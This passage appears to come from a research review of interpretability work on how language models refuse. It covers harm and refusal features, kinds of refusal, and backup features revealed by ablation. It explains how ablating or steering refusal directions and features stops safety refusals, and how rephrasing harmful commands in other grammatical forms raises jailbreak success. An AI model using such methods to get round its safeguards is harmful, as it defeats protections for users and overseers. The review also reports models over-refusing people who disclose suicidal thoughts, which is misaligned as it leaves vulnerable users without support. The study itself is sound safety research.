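| Suppression of refusal features, random features steered | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Fall in the probability of "I", harm features steered | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Fall in the probability of "I", random features steered | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Reversing the harm features removed about half of the refusal features' activation. Changes in a model only travel forwards through its layers, so at least some of the harm features must be upstream of the refusal features. The same loss of activation accompanied a much smaller fall in the probability of "I" in Llama than in Gemma, so Llama's ten shared features may be only part of what produces its refusals.

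The random-feature control is weaker than its size suggests. The intervention multiplies each feature's activation by a constant, which has no effect on inactive features, and most features in a random set are inactive on any given prompt. Using a set 100 times as large compensates for some of this, but probably not all. A better control would use features that are just as active on the request but unrelated to harm.

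The larger weakness is the definition of a harm feature as any feature on one category's list that is missing from at least one other list, regardless of what the feature represents. Even a feature shared by six categories counts. Yeo and colleagues found partly shared features for violence, legal terminology and consequences, although legal terminology isn't a harm. They speculate that such features form intermediate steps, with harm leading to thoughts of legality, then of consequences, then to refusal.

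The counting can also err in the other direction. A feature that makes the model recommend a doctor might contribute only to refusals about physical harm, and would then count as a harm feature. A feature that represents "this request is harmful" for any type of harm would appear on all seven lists, so it would count as a refusal feature. The method can't distinguish a general representation of harm from a disposition to refuse, and the claim depends on that distinction.

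Both groups also include only features that align well with the refusal direction, so the suppression may have a simpler explanation. If decoder vectors have length 1 and a harm feature has the average cosine of 0.19 with that direction, lowering its activation from 10 to −10 reduces the refusal component of the residual stream by $20 \times 0.19 = 3.8$, whatever the feature represents. The residual stream carries this change to later layers, where any feature that reads from the same direction becomes less active.

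In that case, the earlier features would still causally affect the later ones, but the model would not be deriving refusal from "fraud". The control with random features can't rule this out, because random features have a cosine near zero on average. The experiment is therefore good evidence about causal order but only modest evidence that the earlier features represent harm.

### Global weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku

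*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar picture without using the refusal direction to select features. It studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku through a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, a sparse network that stands in for the model's MLP layers. Most of the study uses attribution graphs, which each trace the features behind one output token on one prompt. But a transcoder also has global weights, which estimate how strongly each feature affects each other feature regardless of the prompt. The paper's version averages these effects over many texts, giving more weight to texts where the receiving feature is strongly active.

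Researchers started with one feature that responds to harmful requests in general and traced its connections in both directions. Upstream, they found features for particular harms or categories of harm, such as backdoors in the context of hacking. These features are mostly active on the kind of text models see in pretraining, whether or not it includes a request to an assistant. Downstream, in deeper layers, they found refusal features. The general feature and others like it lie between these two groups and are typically active when a user makes a harmful or inappropriate request in a conversation with an assistant.

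To check this, the researchers computed attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and ranked features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and the global weights connect these features strongly to one another, so the structure is not an artifact of the feature they started from. The features' output directions fall into several loose groups by meaning, which suggests a mechanism more complicated than a single switch between refusing and answering.

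The main addition to the account is a set of features for harmful requests, which sit between features for harmful subjects and features for refusal. A feature for hacking backdoors also has to be active on news reports and security manuals, so a model that refused whenever it was active would be useless for both. A feature for harmful requests can combine the subject with the fact that a user wants help with it. Lindsey and colleagues describe a possible funnel, in which many specific harm features feed a few general ones, and these trigger one or more standard forms of refusal. They leave open how narrow the funnel is, and whether it ends in a yes-or-no choice or in different refusals for different reasons.

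They also suggest that the funnel arises because the model learns about many kinds of harm separately during pretraining, and safety training then connects them to new, general features for harmful requests, and those to refusal. Part of the evidence is that dictionaries trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal features. But a dictionary learns only from the activations it receives, and assistants' refusals are presumably rare in pretraining text, so the dictionaries might have missed refusal features that the model had. Yeo and colleagues used SAEs from base models, which had not yet had safety training, and still found features that control refusal in the chat models. Many of these concern caution or approval, so safety training may partly reuse older features instead of creating new ones.

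Global weights and average influence both describe the transcoder, which only approximates Claude. They show a pattern across 200 prompts, but the researchers did not intervene on each of those prompts to confirm that the chain operates there. The evidence is therefore broader but less direct than that of Yeo and colleagues, who intervened in every category.

Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the refusal direction may represent harm in general more than the assistant's refusal, although their interventions on Claude agree with earlier findings that the direction controls refusal. They add that Claude may simply have had stronger safety training than the models in earlier studies, so that stopping a refusal requires intervening further upstream.

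If they are right, the features in the other experiments need new labels. Lee and colleagues would have found features for specific harms that increase a general representation of harm, one step earlier than they thought. Some of Yeo and colleagues' shared features could also be general harm features. The order would stay the same, but the boundary between harm and refusal would lie later in the model. The main evidence against this reading is that other researchers have found a separate direction for harmfulness, which can remain when a jailbreak has suppressed refusal. A general representation of harm should not disappear while the model still represents the request as harmful. Both readings might be partly right if the refusal direction represents something in between, such as a request that the assistant should not fulfil.

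### Features that track phrasing

Refusal also depends on upstream features that have no evident connection to harm. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful commands and 100 similar-sounding harmless ones, and rewrote each in seven other grammatical forms, including questions and conditional sentences, without changing its meaning. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave a harmful answer in at least one of ten attempts. In all 16 models tested, with up to 70 billion parameters, the success rate for the form in which attacks worked most often was 15 to 71 percentage points higher than for commands.

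The models' activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. For each layer, the researchers averaged the activations over a request and compared the result with the averages for harmful and for harmless commands. This test classified about 70% of requests correctly, and its accuracy hardly changed with grammatical form, while the rate of harmful answers changed a great deal. An accuracy of 70% is modest when guessing gives 50%, though the harmless requests were chosen to resemble the harmful ones. The stability of the accuracy matters more than its level because it supports the claim that representing harm and refusing are distinct.

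To find what else was involved, Klerings and colleagues applied Lee and colleagues' gradient method to Gemma-2-2B with two changes. They averaged the scores over harmful requests the model had answered, instead of a few handwritten harmless ones. They also kept only features that were more active on commands than on conditional sentences in a separate collection of ordinary text, so that the selection would reflect grammar and not the subjects of the harmful requests. From the top 50 features in each of the first five layers, they hand-picked those whose labels concerned grammar or phrasing.

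The most effective feature is labelled as representing imperative verbs and commands. Amplifying it made Gemma refuse all 97 harmful requests in other grammatical forms that it had previously answered. Amplifying three random features at the same strength did so in 18% of cases on average. The researchers had tuned the strength for the chosen feature, which slightly favours it, but this is far too small an advantage to explain the gap. The 18% is also a reason for caution about Lee and colleagues' results, because amplifying almost any feature can sometimes cause a refusal when a request is already near the borderline. Similar features in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B turned 97% and 98% of such answers into refusals.

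Amplifying the feature had less effect on harmless requests that sound harmful, turning between 49% and 66% of Gemma's answers into refusals, depending on the grammatical form. Three other models refused almost none of 60 everyday commands, so commands alone don't cause refusals. Klerings and colleagues compare this to a soft AND gate, in which the model refuses when a request both seems harmful and is phrased as an instruction, though a strong signal of one can partly make up for a weak signal of the other.

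Imperative phrasing clearly contributes to refusal, but the model usually refuses a request it represents as harmful enough even without that phrasing. This contradicts the paper's stronger conclusion that grammatical form is necessary for refusal. Gemma refused 98 of the 100 harmful requests phrased as statements. Reducing the imperative feature on harmful commands stopped the refusal in 23% of cases, and only 8% of the commands got a harmful answer.

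Counting the categories in which a feature appears could easily misclassify a phrasing feature as a refusal feature. If the requests in every category had the same grammatical form, a feature for that form could appear on every list. This is another reason not to conclude from a shared feature's steering effect that it represents refusal.

Klerings and colleagues trace the dependence on phrasing to safety training data. In three public collections of training data for chat models, between 59% and 87% of the prompts at each stage of training ended with a command instead of a question. The researchers then trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on a mix in which 1% of the examples taught it to refuse. When those examples were all commands, attacks phrased as commands never succeeded, but 85% of those phrased as conditional sentences did. When the examples varied in form, the success rate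 fell to 8% for conditional sentences but rose to 23% for commands, perhaps because fewer of the refusal examples were commands. Both runs used the same base model, so the refusal examples alone determined how much refusal depended on phrasing. This fits Lindsey and colleagues' hypothesis that models already represent harms after pretraining, and that safety training determines when those representations lead to a refusal.

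## Refusals of different kinds and the features that tell them apart

Models refuse for different reasons, though the replies often sound alike. A model may decline because the request could cause harm, because it doesn't know the answer, because the user has asked about its instructions, or because the user may be at risk and the model avoids the subject.

Models may have a separate mechanism for each kind of refusal, or they may make a single decision to refuse and then word the refusal to fit the request. If the mechanisms are separate, ablating the features behind one kind should leave the others intact. If there is only one, an edit meant to stop a model from saying "I don't know" could also stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

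### Refusing by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar to the model, which apologized instead of answering. In the attribution graph for the first token of the apology, sport-related features pushed towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. In other texts, the "can't answer" features are active when an assistant challenges a question's premise or says it has too little information.

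In Claude, features that are active in almost any dialogue with an assistant directly activate the "can't answer" features, which therefore seem to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names add to this activation. They too appear to be on by default, since a generic feature for first names helps activate them.

When Claude knows the answer, other features must switch off its default refusal. When the same question named Michael Jordan, features related to Jordan activated features for known entities and known answers. These inhibited the "can't answer" features, and Claude replied "Basketball".

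The results of most of the interventions were consistent with this account. Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin question made Claude name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Inhibiting them on the Jordan question, which asked for a one-word answer, sometimes produced "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question did not make Claude refuse, perhaps because the features for Jordan were still inhibiting the default. The successful interventions needed strengths well above the features' activations on the original prompts. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

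The same features help explain some wrong answers. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, Claude said it couldn't confidently name one. But when asked the same about the better-known Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper that he did not write. Several known-entity and known-answer features were weakly active on Karpathy's name, and strongly inhibiting them made Claude refuse. Recognizing the name was apparently enough to suppress the default refusal, even though Claude didn't know the answer.

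This circuit produces a refusal unless features for familiar names prevent it, whereas the circuit for harmful requests produces one only when harm features push Claude towards it. The early stages of the two circuits therefore look separate, but these experiments don't show whether the circuits meet later.

### Opening words and tone in a small model

The default differs between models. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 402 incorrectly and refused only 147. All the refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and it guessed when asked about obscure older facts. Qwen therefore seems to answer by default and refuse when a recent date cues it to. Llama 3.2 3B is closer to Claude, since it refused 97.5% of the recent questions that it failed to answer correctly. Kazei suggests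 that post-training determines the default.

Qwen's refusals typically open with "As of my knowledge cutoff". Of the seven features in its refusal direction, one promotes this opening and the other six concern tone. Kazei added the opening feature's decoder vector at the end of 30 questions that Qwen had answered incorrectly. A refusal opening became the most likely next token in all 30 cases, but only about a third of the full replies were refusals. In the rest, Qwen began with "As" and then gave an answer. Forcing the opening words without changing the activations led to about the same share of refusals, so the feature seems to cause refusals only through its effect on the first token.

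The evidence about tone is weaker. The apology feature was active on 97% of refusals, but adding its direction never made Qwen open with an apology. Kazei links the other features to politeness and hedging based on their activity and the words their directions promote, but does not test them by intervention. The SAE was trained on the base version of Qwen and captured only about half of the variance in these activations, so another SAE might split the direction into different features.

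### Eleven categories of refusal

Joad and colleagues compared eleven categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. Two cover requests that the model can't fulfil, either because they need abilities it lacks or because they treat it as a person. Two cover questions that are incomplete or have no definite answer, and the last covers harmless requests that models refuse by mistake.

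The researchers computed a refusal direction for each category from 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma, the directions for hate speech and crime had a cosine similarity of 0.92, while those for general safety and incomplete requests had a similarity of only 0.13. Repeated samples from one category gave nearly identical directions, so sampling noise can't explain the differences. Subject matter alone can't explain them either, because every category covered many topics.

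Despite these differences, adding any of the directions made Gemma refuse more. The researchers used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the model normally refused half of each group. At high strength, every direction raised the refusal rate to at least 92% in both groups. Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob. However, steering this strong leaves little room for the directions to differ. At a moderate strength, Gemma refused every harmless prompt with the direction for crime and 47% with the one for incomplete requests. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests left both refusal rates at about half, even at the strength used for the main results.

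The directions differed more clearly in the reasons given for refusing. The researchers steered Gemma on 25 harmful prompts that it already refused. With the directions for unsupported requests and for requests that treat the model as a person, every refusal cited the model's limitations. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of refusals cited an unclear request. For example, when asked how to steal money from an old woman, Gemma's response was that it didn't understand. The effect was less consistent in Llama. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, safety was still the most common reason, at 48%.

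The researchers rewrote the safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities but kept their topics, to separate the reason for refusal from the topic. After they rebuilt the direction, refusals citing inability rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. When they rewrote the prompts as unclear requests instead, refusals of the intended kind fell from 14 to 11. Joad and colleagues suggest that a model may keep citing safety whenever the request is obviously harmful.

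Removing directions gives less support to the idea that a single mechanism controls all refusals. Removing a safety direction from Gemma ended all refusals in three safety categories, but between 34% and 45% of refusals remained in the four categories about inability or missing information. The mechanisms therefore overlap, but the remaining refusals must depend on something else.

In another test, removing the direction for any one category stopped at most 14% of Gemma's refusals, although adding any one of these directions had caused refusals. Adding a large amount of a direction can cause refusals even if only part of it affects the shared mechanism, but removing it won't stop them if the model can still refuse in another way. Removing a direction built from short, clearly refused questions in all the categories worked better, stopping on average 96% of refusals in the safety group but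 only 35% of the others.

The researchers also looked for features the categories share. They ranked Gemma's SAE features by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on answered ones, and kept the top 1,000 for each category. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 features appeared on all eleven lists. These counts probably exaggerate the overlap. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* gives an average of about 91 active features for one of the same dictionaries, so a list of 1,000 must include many that are rarely active. Ten of the eleven categories also drew on the same pool of harmless prompts, which could produce shared features without a shared refusal mechanism.

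Steering gives better evidence that the highest-ranked features affect refusal. Adding the average decoder vector of a category's top ten features increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, while random features had much weaker effects. Some high-ranking features appeared in several categories, and others were specific to harassment, exact predictions of the future or audio transcription.

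The labels make it hard to tell what the shared features represent. GPT-4 labelled one of these features as a request for harmful public messages when it was given prompts from all the categories, and as a request for an unsupported medium when it was given only prompts beyond the model's abilities. The feature could represent refusal in general, with its label depending on the examples, or it could respond to two unrelated kinds of request.

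### Questions about the model itself

A more direct test is to ablate the features for one kind of refusal and see what happens to another. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova did this in Gemma-2-9B with harmful requests and questions about the model itself, most of which asked for its hidden instructions or safety rules. For each kind, they found a direction that separated it from ordinary questions, and the two directions were about 75 degrees apart. They then ablated the 250 features most aligned with one direction or the other at a middle layer.

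| Features ablated | Harmful requests refused | Questions about the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 250 aligned with harm | 55% | 100% |
| 250 aligned with self-reference | 95% | 35% |

Ablating random features changed neither rate. This is the clearest evidence for separate mechanisms, but the study is small. The researchers used 10 prompts per category to find the directions and 10 to 20 to test them, so one reply changes a rate by at least five points. Sets of 250 features are also too large to show which features matter. Only three of the 15 features that ranked highest for harm had labels directly related to harm.

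The fall to 35% also overstates how much Gemma revealed about itself. That figure comes from matching typical refusal phrases, including some evasive ones. A language model judge classified 65% of replies as refusals and 35% as deflections before the ablation, and 40% as refusals and 50% as deflections afterwards, leaving 10% that were neither. Most of the lost refusals had become evasive answers, and the judge found no clear increase in compliance. For harmful requests, compliance did increase, and 25% of replies were neither refusals nor deflections.

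Khindkar and Povarova also compared layers to test whether the model has two separate circuits or two detectors that feed a shared one. Ablating self-reference features already had some effect at layer 9, while ablating harm features had almost none until layer 20. The researchers take this as evidence for separate circuits. At layer 31, however, ablating harm features also increased compliance with questions about the model, and many of the top features there concern apologies and warnings. These results fit separate detectors with a shared final stage at least as well, but the researchers tested only three of the model's 42 layers, which is too few to decide between the two explanations.

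In a last experiment, the researchers added the direction for harmful requests while Gemma responded to questions about itself. Gemma still refused at least 80% of them, but its rate of safety-related language rose from 2.55 to 10.37 terms per 100 tokens. Adding a random direction gave a rate of no more than 2.16. When asked for its hidden instructions, Gemma now said it couldn't provide information that might harm others. The list of terms included phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the rise reflects a more formulaic way of refusing. The reverse experiment had a much smaller effect. The direction for harm therefore changes how Gemma explains a refusal it would have made anyway, which is a further reason not to treat that explanation as evidence of the cause.

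### Refusing someone who may be at risk

People who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts are usually looking for support, so refusing to engage with them can do harm. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on three collections of posts expressing suicidal thoughts. Phi-4-mini failed to engage with 21% to 28% of the posts and Llama-3.1-8B with 10% to 19%. These figures include replies that only referred the person elsewhere.

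The researchers computed a refusal direction for each of the two models from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, leaving out anything about suicide or self-harm. They tested it on all the posts each model had refused and a similar number it had not. Removing the direction almost ended explicit refusals. In Phi-4-mini, the rate fell from 20–31% to at most 0.7%. Removing a random direction had little effect. The models therefore seem to refuse people in distress partly through the mechanism they use for harmful requests. As Goel and colleagues point out, this doesn't mean the models interpret the posts as harmful requests.

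Softer forms of refusal persisted more in Phi-4-mini. On Reddit posts, the share of replies that did not engage fell only from 35% to 19%, while in Llama it fell from 34% to almost zero. Gemma's evasive answers about itself are similar in that an intervention removes the explicit refusal but the model still avoids the request.

After the removal, the models refused less often, but more of their replies had problems. An AI judge checked each reply for problems such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information. The share of Phi-4-mini's replies to the Reddit posts that had at least one problem rose from 45% to 71%, and Llama's share rose from 48% to 72%. Both models also mentioned the risk of suicide less often.

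Guidance written with clinicians reduced both refusals and problems in the replies, and it lowered the component of the models' activations along the refusal direction. When the researchers restored that component in Phi-4-mini, refusals of the Reddit posts rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but the share of replies with problems rose only from 2.9% to 3.7%. The guidance must therefore have improved the replies mainly in ways other than lowering this component. In Llama, restoring the component did not bring refusals back.

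Goel and colleagues also built attribution graphs for 20 inattentive replies from three smaller models. In Gemma-2-2B, features for distress led to hedging and negation. In Llama-3.2-1B, features for suicide led to features for depression, and then to apologies and the style of forum posts. These graphs suggest that a model can detect the risk and still respond badly, but the researchers did not test these links with interventions.

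### Separate mechanisms or one decision

Not knowing an answer and refusing for safety are useful to compare because they call for different replies and have no obvious common cause. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, looked for a direction common to three kinds of unanswerable question: those with missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics or false premises. Adding this direction to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B made the models decline 78% to 100% of answerable questions from the same datasets.

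Refusals produced with the direction for unanswerable questions were worded differently from safety refusals. When Llama was asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, this direction led it to say there was no record of such a person, while the ordinary refusal direction led it to say it couldn't provide the information.

Subtracting the direction for unanswerable questions nevertheless weakened safety refusals. The models stopped refusing between 72% and 100% of harmful requests, even though the direction was built without any harmful requests. Lim and colleagues then removed that direction's overlap with the refusal direction. The effect became weaker in two of the three models but did not disappear, so the overlap can't fully explain it.

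This is strong evidence that the mechanisms affect each other, but weaker evidence that they are the same. Subtracting a fixed vector can push activations well beyond their normal range, and in Llama and Qwen the vector was about two-thirds as long as a typical activation. Ablating specific features, as Khindkar and Povarova did, is a more selective test. Lim and colleagues also counted any valid reply that wasn't a refusal, harmful or not.

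Differences between datasets could also create a false overlap. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, reduced this problem with pairs of prompts that differ only in the reason to refuse. In one pair, both prompts are questions about who wrote a novel, but one title is real and the other is invented. They computed directions for ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm in Qwen3-4B. Steering along one direction also affected the other kinds of refusal, while steering along random vectors did not. The directions therefore seem to share a component that doesn't come from mismatched datasets.

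*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same model. It compares the weight update that would teach Qwen3-4B to admit ignorance with the one that would teach it to refuse harmful requests. The two updates had a cosine similarity of −0.03, and training on a single example of admitting ignorance did not reduce refusals of harmful requests. But in a space with billions of dimensions, even related updates can easily be almost perpendicular, and perpendicular updates can still affect the same activations. The result shows that developers can train one behaviour without damaging the other, which could be true even if the two share a mechanism.

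Models seem to detect different reasons to refuse through partly separate features, which feed later stages that overlap to varying degrees. Neither of the original readings fully fits this. The overlap appears large between harmful requests and disclosures of suicidal thoughts, and smaller between safety refusals and refusals of requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The wording of a refusal depends on both the detectors and the later stages, so it isn't just a style that the model adds after deciding.

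How much Claude's two circuits overlap is still unknown. A direct test would inhibit the "can't answer" features on a harmful request, and the harmful-request features on the question about Michael Batkin. If inhibiting each set of features stopped only the kind of refusal it is associated with, a shared final decision would be much less plausible.

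## Redundancy among refusal features

When several features do the same job, the model can lose any one of them and still refuse, so testing them one at a time may suggest that none matters.

### Necessary, sufficient, minimal and redundant

A set of features is necessary for a refusal if ablating the whole set stops the refusal. It is sufficient if it can produce the refusal by itself, for instance when a researcher gives its features their values from a harmful prompt while the model runs on a harmless one. A necessary set is minimal if leaving any one feature out of the ablation would let the refusal return. A feature is redundant if ablating it alone changes nothing because other features can take its place. (Papers on jailbreaks often call a set "sufficient" when ablating it is enough to stop a refusal. Here, such a set is necessary.)

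Suppose a model refuses whenever the activations of features A and B add up to more than 2. In one version of the model, both features are active on a harmful prompt. In the other, A suppresses B, so B is active only when A is missing.

| Ablated | Both normally active: A + B | A suppresses B: A + B | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 + 3 = 7 | 4 + 0 = 4 | Refusal |
| A | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | Refusal |
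| B | 4 + 0 = 4 | 4 + 0 = 4 | Refusal |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | Answer |

Ablating one feature at a time finds neither, because either one is sufficient for refusal, even though removing both would prevent it. Gradients miss them too, because a slightly lower total would still be above the threshold of 2. The two versions differ only in whether B is active before any intervention. In the second version, B is a backup feature, which is inactive in normal use and takes over when another feature is removed.

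*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) built a tiny transformer with this either-or logic and tested three search methods on it, but none found both inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed that the reverse test, which starts from the altered state and restores parts of the model, finds either-or pairs but misses parts that work only together. Testing every combination isn't practical, since even 110 features have 5,995 pairs and about 10³³ subsets.

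Refusal seems somewhat redundant. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) removed each attention head of Qwen2.5-1.5B in turn, and the refusal rate never fell. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, two attribution methods chose sets of neurons that overlapped by only 3–6%, yet switching off either set increased refusals. This shows there are many ways to cause refusal, but the paper makes no claim about which neurons a normal refusal needs.

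### Ablating features on 861 harmful prompts

Prakash and colleagues looked for necessary sets of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first collected features that align with the refusal direction. For each harmful prompt, they then discarded the features that had little influence on the probability of "I". Finally, they used a statistical model of interactions between features to find related features that the first two steps had missed. They counted an ablation as successful if a classifier judged the reply harmful.

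| Result | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct features after the second stage | 2,538 | 110 |
| Share of prompts where ablation succeeded | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Selected features that were inactive | 1,656 | 77 |
| Successes with all selected features ablated | about 284 | about 603 |
| Successes with the inactive features left out | 103 | 372 |
| Distinct features after the third stage | 2,702 | 556 |
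| Share of prompts where ablation succeeded | 0.31 | 0.57 |

As a control, the researchers ablated the same number of randomly chosen active features on each prompt. Ablating these succeeded on five prompts in Gemma and none in Llama, so the selected features matter.

The feature counts are harder to interpret because they are totals over all prompts, not the size of the set that any one refusal depends on. They also depend heavily on how many candidates the researchers allowed. For Llama, they took ten from each layer and report 110 features from eleven layers, so every candidate from those layers passed the second stage on at least one prompt. For Gemma, they allowed up to 200 per layer, and the 2,538 features are about nine-tenths of the maximum the search could have returned. The difference between 2,538 and 110 is therefore weak evidence of how the two models differ.

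The sets are also not necessarily minimal. The second stage kept or discarded features in blocks of five, so a feature with no influence could remain because it shared a block with an influential one. Repeating the process with three random orders and keeping only the features that remained every time would have removed some of these, but probably not all.

The third stage provides some evidence against redundancy in Llama. Ablating only the features added at that stage succeeded on 330 of 372 prompts. If they were substitutes for the earlier features, the model should have kept refusing, because the earlier ones were not ablated. Since both sets are necessary, they look more like sequential steps than substitutes. Ablating the added features also switched off an average of 12% of the active second-stage features and reduced the activation of the rest by 81%, which fits this reading. In Gemma,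 ablating the added features alone succeeded on only eight prompts.

### Features that switch on after ablation

The main finding is that leaving inactive features out of the ablation reduced successes by about 64% in Gemma and 38% in Llama. This is unexpected because ablating a feature whose activation is zero subtracts nothing, so leaving it out should make no difference.

Prakash and colleagues infer that ablating the active features switches on silent ones, which then keep the refusal going, as feature B does in the second version of the example. They compare this to the finding in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that when researchers removed one attention layer, another increased its effect to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation in several models but described it as imperfect and noisy.

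The first half of the inference, that at least some of the silent features became active, is almost certainly right, because a feature that stayed at zero throughout could not have changed the result. This was also observed directly in Llama, where 74% of the silent features became active on template tokens after the active features were ablated. An attribution graph of the original prompt would not include these features, since it shows only active ones.

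The claim that these features are backups for refusal is much less certain because of where they became active. In Llama, about 97% of the features that switched on did so on the begin-of-text token, a marker that comes before every prompt. Each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so activations at this first token are the same whatever the user asks. A feature that switches on there must therefore be responding to the ablation, not to the harmful request. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) point out in *BOS Summary* that later tokens nevertheless attend heavily to this position.

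Such a feature could still affect refusal. When Zhu and colleagues let the first token gather information from the prompt at one layer, later layers attended less to the first token and more to the prompt's content. An ablation that disturbs the model's activations at the first token might likewise change how the model processes the whole request, and so whether it refuses, even if the model has no backup mechanism.

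The SAEs are also least reliable at the first token, where activations can be very unusual. Prakash and colleagues used public SAEs from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) and *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), both of which excluded this token from training. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounted for 97% of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B's activations, but only 3% once they excluded the first token. When they trained SAEs with this token included, 62 features were active almost only there, and just 3% of those features reappeared after retraining with a different random seed. Their experiments on other models suggest that features of this kind partly cancel one another, so ablating one can do damage just by leaving the others uncancelled.

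The case for backups is stronger in Gemma, where silent features switched on at many different tokens and the first token accounted for only 16% of the activity. Prakash and colleagues also increased these features' activation on the first token of harmless requests. In Gemma, this produced descriptions of meditation as potentially harmful and, at higher settings, claims that it was illegal and refusals to answer. In Llama, it mostly produced broken text with repeated "no"s. At least some of Gemma's silent features can therefore promote refusal, although a comparison with random features would make this more convincing.

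#### Activations outside the normal range

Setting many features to zero across many layers can put a model into states it never reaches in normal use, where features may switch on for reasons unrelated to refusal. Llama shows signs of this, as its cross-entropy loss on ordinary text rose from 2.46 to 3.35 under feature ablation but stayed at 2.46 when the refusal direction was removed. Gemma's loss rose only from 3.40 to 3.55 under feature ablation. Llama's increase is large, although Prakash and colleagues describe the increase as slight.

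The random-feature control shows that ablating an equal number of random features isn't enough to stop refusals. It is less useful for ruling out damage to the model, because the selected features all align with the refusal direction. Removing them together moves the activation far in one direction, whereas the effects of removing random features partly cancel.

#### SAEs from the base model

Both dictionaries come from base models, but Prakash and colleagues applied them to chat models. The mismatch seems small on ordinary web text. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) replaced Gemma-2-2B's activations with SAE reconstructions, which added 0.863 to the base model's loss and 0.886 to the chat model's. The mismatch could be larger on refusals.

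This could also make a feature look inactive when the chat model does represent its concept. These SAEs set a feature to zero if its value is below a threshold, and a threshold that suits the base model may be slightly too high for the chat model. A small shift would then seem to switch the feature on.

#### Selection by one token

The second stage relied on the probability of "I". Yeo and colleagues' results suggest that this measure can favour features that have little to do with refusal, which may explain why some features were selected. It can't explain why leaving out the inactive features reduced successes, because the classifier judged success from whole replies.

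### How to test for backup features

The most useful change would be to replace zero ablation with patching from a matched harmless prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for a model's components, while the model does produce the values taken from a real prompt. The activations at the first token are identical in the two prompts, so the patch would leave that position unchanged. If silent features still switched on, and the model refused again when the researchers left them out of the patch, backups would become the best explanation. If the effect disappeared, it probably came from zero ablation.

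Another check would be to apply the original ablation to harmless prompts. Backups for refusing harmful requests should switch on mainly for those requests, whereas side effects of the ablation should appear for both kinds of prompt. Repeating the experiment with SAEs trained on the chat model, from several random seeds, would test whether the silent features depend on the dictionary. Khindkar and Povarova used an SAE trained on the chat model in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, and many refusals survived their ablation. But they ablated features in only one layer, so the surviving refusals can be explained without backups.

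Researchers could also weaken the active features gradually. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, did this with components that help four models judge whether statements are true. As they weakened the main components, 52 of 81 later components changed their contributions roughly in proportion, in the direction that compensated for the loss. The researchers conclude that these later components had been counteracting the main ones all along. A backup, by contrast, should stay inactive until the main features become weak. For SAE features, researchers would need to record values before the SAE applies its threshold, because the threshold alone could make a gradual change look sudden.

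A final test would remove the selected features and repeat the search. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this after finding a circuit for whether something is animate, and the second search found almost nothing that could replace it. If a second search for refusal features succeeded, it would show that another set of features can support refusal. Failure would be less informative, because the backup might be in the error term, which has no features to find.

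*SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026) gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. The researchers held SAE features at values that made a model refuse, then searched for a small change to its activations that would bring back the original answer. They found one in 95.8% of the cases they tested. The selected features stayed close to their set values, and the change worked mainly through the error term. Since the researchers had to search for the change, the result doesn't show that a model would compensate this way by itself.

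### Code, punctuation and the idea of a small circuit

Of the 110 features that Prakash and colleagues selected in Llama, 22 concern punctuation and 4 concern programming, while 59 fit no clear theme. These 26 features are 24% of the total and a bare majority of the 51 that have a theme, so the paper overstates its result when it reports that a majority of the selected features concern programming or punctuation. In Gemma, a keyword search of the labels found 477 punctuation or programming features, also less than a quarter of the total. Features for harm, violence or safety are rarer, with 7 in Llama and 76 in Gemma.

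Some of the code and punctuation features may respond to the chat template, whose unusual markers can resemble code. Others may have been kept only because they affect the first token of the reply. Or these features may actually contribute to refusal, since a feature that is mainly useful for processing code can still write a little along the refusal direction.

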